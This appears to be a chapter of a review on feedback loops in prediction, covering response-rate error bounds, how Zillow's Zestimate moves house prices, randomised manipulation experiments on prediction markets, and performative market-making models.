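The limit on the model's excess error, which is how much worse it does than the best available model on the same data, depends on the response rate. One part of this limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another part rises with m/n, the share of drivers who react, and remains however many drivers the company tests, unless that share also falls towards zero. If the feedback is strong, retraining on the same drivers after they have reacted can increase this second part exponentially. In the worst case, test drivers behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the app looks accurate until its release.

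No traffic data support the bound on the gap between a model's error on new cases and its training error. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate it with German employment records, in which 1,816 of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs had some change in their data within 14 days. The bound was 0.30 in the units of the model's loss function, of which 0.29 came from the response rate. For reactions in the wider population, they used real records of 41,585 people but simulated who received job training and assumed that everyone who received it found work. They describe both exercises as illustrations because a real application would require records of past predictions.

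Counting only the drivers who reroute can also understate the response. In the two-road example, the false report made 400 of the 4,000 drivers switch roads, a rate of 10 per cent, but it changed travel times for all 4,000. The rate in the formal result includes everyone whose data change, so it would be 100 per cent for a model that predicts travel times.

The response rate can't distinguish a false accident report from a true one, because the same 400 drivers switch routes either way. Only a measurement on the main road can show whether there has been an accident.

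## Financial and housing forecasts

House prices have no measure that is independent of forecasts, whereas a road sensor measures traffic speed regardless of what an app predicted. A buyer and a seller agree on the sale price, and both may have looked up an estimate first. If an inflated estimate leads to a higher price, the sale appears to confirm the estimate and raises the estimates for similar houses nearby.

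### How far the Zestimate moves prices

The American property website Zillow publishes an automatic valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. When a home is for sale, the Zestimate is shown directly under the seller's asking price. The algorithm averages the prices of comparable homes, somewhat as a human valuer would.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They needed the Zestimates that buyers and sellers had actually seen, which Zillow's own historical charts don't show because the company recalculates past Zestimates with its latest algorithm.

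A high Zestimate and a high price may both reflect a good house. To test whether Zestimates themselves affect prices, the researchers used three updates to the algorithm, in April, June and October 2019. Each update abruptly changed the Zestimates of most homes, although the homes had not changed. If prices followed these changes, the Zestimate was probably the cause. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not happen to change how they valued the same features at the same times.

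Sellers responded strongly to the Zestimate, and buyers responded much less. A Zestimate 1 per cent higher raised the listing price by 0.73 per cent, or by 0.58 per cent when the researchers used only homes listed within about a month of an update. Among homes with the same listing price, the same increase raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent. The sale-price estimate is less certain because it rests on 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh (Texas does not require owners to disclose sale prices). Without the June update, it falls to 0.05 per cent and is too imprecise to rule out zero. The researchers found no clear effect on whether a home sold or how quickly.

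The 0.08 leaves out any effect that reaches the sale price through the listing price. In the data, homes with a listing price 1 per cent higher sold for about 0.94 per cent more, but much of that may be because better houses both list and sell for more. The feedback strength b for sale prices would be nearly 0.8 if the listing price caused all of that difference, and about 0.1 if it caused none. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates and got an average of 0.15, which means that adding $10,000 to a Zestimate raises the expected sale price by $1,500.

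Listing and sale prices also influence Zestimates. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate was about $223,000 before homes went on the market and $249,000 afterwards, close to the average listing price of $253,000. A home's Zestimate changes again when it sells, and both prices affect the Zestimates of comparable homes. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more.

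### Whether the errors last

Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes to test how this loop affects an error. In week 21 they raised every Zestimate by a random amount, 20 per cent on average. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks.

The error fades because each step passes on only part of it. Raising the Zestimate by 20 per cent raises listing prices by about 15 per cent and directly raises sale prices by less than 2 per cent. New Zestimates are also averages over many homes, so errors that vary between homes largely cancel out. When the simulated errors averaged zero, average prices hardly changed.

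The simulation covers a single disturbance. An attacker who kept adding an error would cause a lasting shift, as with the poisoned training data described earlier. The simulated sale price depends only on a baseline and the Zestimate's direct effect. If much of the error also reaches sale prices through listing prices, the error would fade more slowly, but it would still fade as long as b is below 1.

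The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real prices from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They studied homes that were already on the market when the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020. These homes sold for an unexpectedly large share of their listing prices in some zip codes and an unexpectedly small share in others. If feedback preserved these chance differences, prices in the two groups of zip codes should have remained different. Listing prices were about 4 per cent higher in the first group in May and June and 5 per cent higher in July and August. By November and December the gap was about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

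This only moderately supports the simulation. The gap in Zestimates was still about 4 per cent at the end of the year, and the researchers could not distinguish that from zero either. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the pandemic was an outside event, so it does not show what happens to the algorithm's own errors.

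In Silaghi and colleagues' model, errors in an algorithm's house price estimates push prices up whether the estimates are too high or too low. Suppose a house is worth $300,000. If the estimate is $320,000, the house sells for that, and the neighbours conclude that prices have risen. If the estimate is $280,000, well-informed bidders still pay $300,000, and the algorithm attributes the extra $20,000 to the location and raises its estimates for the whole neighbourhood. In a simulated city of about a million houses, prices rose in proportion to the size of the errors. But the model assumes a permanent seller's market in which no house sells below its estimate, so no sale can correct an estimate downwards.

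### An overconfident algorithm

Malik and Manzoor agree that an error in one home's estimate gradually fades, and do not predict price bubbles. They are concerned that people may rely on the estimates more and more.

Suppose again that a house is worth $300,000, and that the algorithm estimates its value at $330,000. If the estimate has a weight of 15 per cent in the sale price, the house sells for $304,500, and the algorithm appears to have missed by $25,500 instead of $30,000. With a weight of 50 per cent it appears to have missed by $15,000, and with a weight of 100 per cent it appears to be exactly right. Zillow shows a range around each Zestimate, based on past errors. As the measured errors shrink, the range narrows, sellers trust the estimate more, and the measured errors shrink again.

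In the model, this continues until everyone relies on the algorithm completely. Sale prices then equal the estimates, and neither has any connection with what buyers would have paid without the algorithm. In the terms used here, b has reached 1, so errors no longer fade.

Fu and colleagues hold people's reliance at the level they measured in 2019, while Malik and Manzoor let it grow. Malik and Manzoor also assume that sellers take the published range at face value and that Zillow does not correct it. If buyers and sellers allowed for the feedback, the problem would shrink but not disappear.

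Some evidence supports parts of this account. Malik and Manzoor found that reliance varied with the width of the range. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average range widened from 22.7 to 24.7 per cent of the home's value, although the average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent. The wider ranges would make sense if the earlier ones had been too narrow, but the researchers accept that this doesn't confirm their model. Their estimate of 15 per cent is far below full reliance. On present evidence, a planted error in the Zestimate would probably fade once the attacker stopped.

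### Zillow's unpublished estimate

An error that fades can still matter a great deal to someone who buys the house before it has faded, and it would be hard to detect from Zillow's headline accuracy figures. Zillow reports a median error of 1.83 per cent for homes on the market and 7.01 per cent for other homes. The first figure is so low largely because the Zestimate for a listed home takes account of the listing price, and most homes sell for close to that price.

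Zillow also calculates an unpublished Zestimate for each home on the market. This version ignores the listing price, as if the home had never gone up for sale, and Zillow uses it to work out the error for off-market homes. According to a December 2024 press report quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are*, about 94 per cent of the published estimates in Austin were within 10 per cent of the sale price, compared with about 66 per cent of the unpublished ones. The unpublished share was 58 per cent in Chicago and 69 per cent in Seattle. Zillow now gives 96 per cent for homes on the market in Austin. The 66 per cent figure comes from the press report alone.

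Zillow accepts information from homeowners. Suppose someone reports a renovation that never happened, and the Zestimate of a $400,000 home rises to $440,000. Based on the response Fu and colleagues measured, the seller would list the home for about $429,000 instead of $400,000. The published Zestimate would then move close to the list price, and it would look almost perfectly accurate if the home sold near that price.

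The unpublished estimate is a better check, but it can still understate the error. It would be around $440,000, less than 3 per cent above the sale price, which is a smaller error than is typical for off-market homes. Nobody sees this estimate while the home is for sale, but the seller saw the public Zestimate before choosing a listing price. To measure the whole error, Zillow would have to hide the Zestimates of some randomly chosen homes well before their owners decided to sell.

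### Random bets on prediction markets

An owner who thinks the local Zestimates are too high can sell only one house, whereas anyone who thinks a prediction market's price is wrong can bet against it. Many economists therefore expected other traders to undo any manipulation quickly.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose users bet with its own currency, which they could turn into donations to charity. The questions ranged from elections and wars to the Oscars. In each market, the researchers chose at random whether to buy enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough "no" shares to lower it by five, or do nothing. The bets opened a ten-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups, which narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after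 60 days.

Traders reversed the bets faster in some markets than in others.

| Type of market | Share of the gap gone after a week | Share in the remaining markets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous day | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| The number of traders was at or above the median | 33% | 17% |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5 per cent level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, the pattern fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders with limited money can't fully reverse a bet, and that some traders treat the new price as a sign that someone knows something they don't. An outside forecast, such as one on Metaculus, gives those traders a reason to doubt the price.

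The researchers repeated the test with four-point shifts in 110 markets that used a currency users could exchange for dollars. Prices again moved only part of the way back over six days. The average bet cost $15.72, and the same bet could also shift the forecasts of any AI system that copies the market price. Moving a price on one of the largest platforms, which the experiment did not cover, would cost far more. But the researchers placed only one bet in each market, and a manipulator could keep betting.

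### The cost of suspicion

People who know that a price may be false can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an accurate one. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this with students at the University of Exeter. In each round, eight students traded while four managers, also students, watched the prices and voted on a policy. One of three possible states was true. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together the traders had enough information to identify the true one. Managers gained 400 points if the winning policy matched the true state, lost 400 if it matched another, and gained 100 if they kept the status quo.

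In some rounds, two of the traders would gain 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was an even chance that manipulators were present.

In markets without manipulators, the highest price identified the true state 93 per cent of the time when everyone knew there were none, and 95 per cent when they did not know. Suspicion therefore left the prices just as useful, but the share of votes that followed the highest price fell from 89 to 76 per cent. The suspicious managers' votes were worth 237 points on average, 37 per cent less than the 374 points they would have been worth if the managers had followed the price.

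That comparison is a little harsh on the managers, because they couldn't know that these rounds had no manipulators. Over all the rounds in which they were unsure, with and without manipulators, following the highest price would have earned 242 points on average, still well above the safe 100 and more than their own votes earned.

When manipulators were present, the highest price was right in 75 per cent of markets if everyone knew about them and in 68 per cent if not. Managers would still have done better by always following it than by keeping things as they were. Instead they often voted against the market, and did worse than if they had ignored it. An unfounded public accusation of tampering could therefore do some of the same damage as tampering, and someone could make one deliberately to get decision makers to ignore an accurate forecast.

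### Why patterns vanish and valuations confirm themselves

In financial markets, people often forecast prices, so trading on a forecast directly moves the outcome. The direction of the effect depends on whether the forecast is about the price level or the remaining gain.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a widely used model values it at $104. Traders buy until the price reaches $103. Their purchases make the valuation look much more accurate, because it is now $1 from the price instead of $4. But they also reduce the gain that new buyers can expect to about 1 per cent, so a forecast that buyers would gain 4 per cent has largely failed.

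Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, examines how trading on forecasts of gains affects their accuracy when many traders use similar algorithms. In a simple case of his model, a share will rise by 4 per cent if nobody trades on the forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast leads to trading that removes one point of the rise. The rise after a forecast f is therefore m(f) = 4 − f. A model that forecasts 4 per cent would have been right on past data, but once traders use it the share does not rise and the forecast is wrong by four points. A model that forecasts 1 per cent would have been three points too low on past data, but once traders use it the share rises by 3 per cent and the forecast is wrong by only two points.

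Schmitt also proves that records from before a model's use cannot reveal how strong this effect will be, whereas randomised trades can. He cites research showing that published patterns in share prices lose predictive power once they are widely known, as well as the crisis of August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies failed at the same time. A trading model's accuracy may therefore drop suddenly because the model has become popular, so the drop alone is poor evidence of tampering.

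Valuations are the subject of Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*. Market makers are traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. If most of them use the same model, their offers pull the market price towards its valuation. The paper describes the price s by

ds = ε(r − s)dt + σdW

Here r is the dominant model's valuation, ε is the strength of the pull, and the last term is random noise. If r stays constant, the average gap between price and valuation shrinks to e^(−εt) of its initial size after a time t. The feedback strength over that time is therefore b = 1 − e^(−εt). With ε = 0.1 per day, b is about 0.5 after a week and 0.95 after a month.

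The equation doesn't include the company's actual value, so the price would follow a false valuation as closely as a true one. The false news reports that misled AI stock forecasters in tests could move prices this way if enough traders followed those forecasters.

Kleitsikas and colleagues assume the pull rather than measure it. They also show that traders who recognise the drift can profit from it, and in their simulations the advantage grew with ε. An attacker who had secretly changed the valuation would be in a good position to profit in the same way. They prove that a stable strategy exists, but this does not make the resulting price correct, as is true of stable models in general. A false share valuation can still be proved wrong later, when the company publishes its profits or goes bankrupt.

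### When the odds influence the event

A bet on who will win an Oscar moves the market price but doesn't affect who wins. As with a tampered rain forecast, comparing the false prices with enough outcomes will reveal the manipulation. But if people who can affect the event are watching the odds, like the depositors in the bank-run example, a false price can change the outcome itself.

*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a conceptual paper by a researcher at the company Devnull, calls a market reflexive if its price affects the outcome. Evidence that somebody moved the price is not evidence that the price affected the outcome.

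The paper's main examples come from the 2024 American election. On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19 per cent before his June debate with Donald Trump to about 50 per cent the next day. Donors and party leaders could see those odds while deciding whether to keep supporting him. But they had also seen the debate, and Nechepurenko does not argue that the market caused their alarm. He expects market odds to influence donors, politicians and journalists more than ordinary voters.

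He also proposes an index to predict which price moves people will act on. Moves score high if they last, come from buying mostly in one direction, and involve many traders. Trump's price rose about 11 points after the debate but was only 2 points above its starting level four hours later, a move that scores about 0.15. After the July assassination attempt on Trump, the price rose by about the same amount and stayed there, which scores about 0.68.

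The index is untested. Nechepurenko had no direct figures on how concentrated trading was, and did not check whether donations or endorsements followed the high-scoring moves. One-sided buying can also come from a single manipulator, as he acknowledges, so part of the index could reward tampering. He cites research that found the most prominent platform of 2024 was the least accurate, which suggests that public attention does not guarantee a reliable price.

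Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets can be used to test directly whether prices change events, because an effect would make "yes" outcomes more common in markets where the bets raised the price. Among the 46 markets that had settled within 60 days, final prices averaged 8.6 points higher where the bet was "yes" than where it was "no", with a margin of error of about 36 points either way. If b were 0.1, a ten-point difference in price would change an event's probability by one point. Detecting that change would take more than 25,000 markets in each group, by the formula used earlier for randomised predictions.
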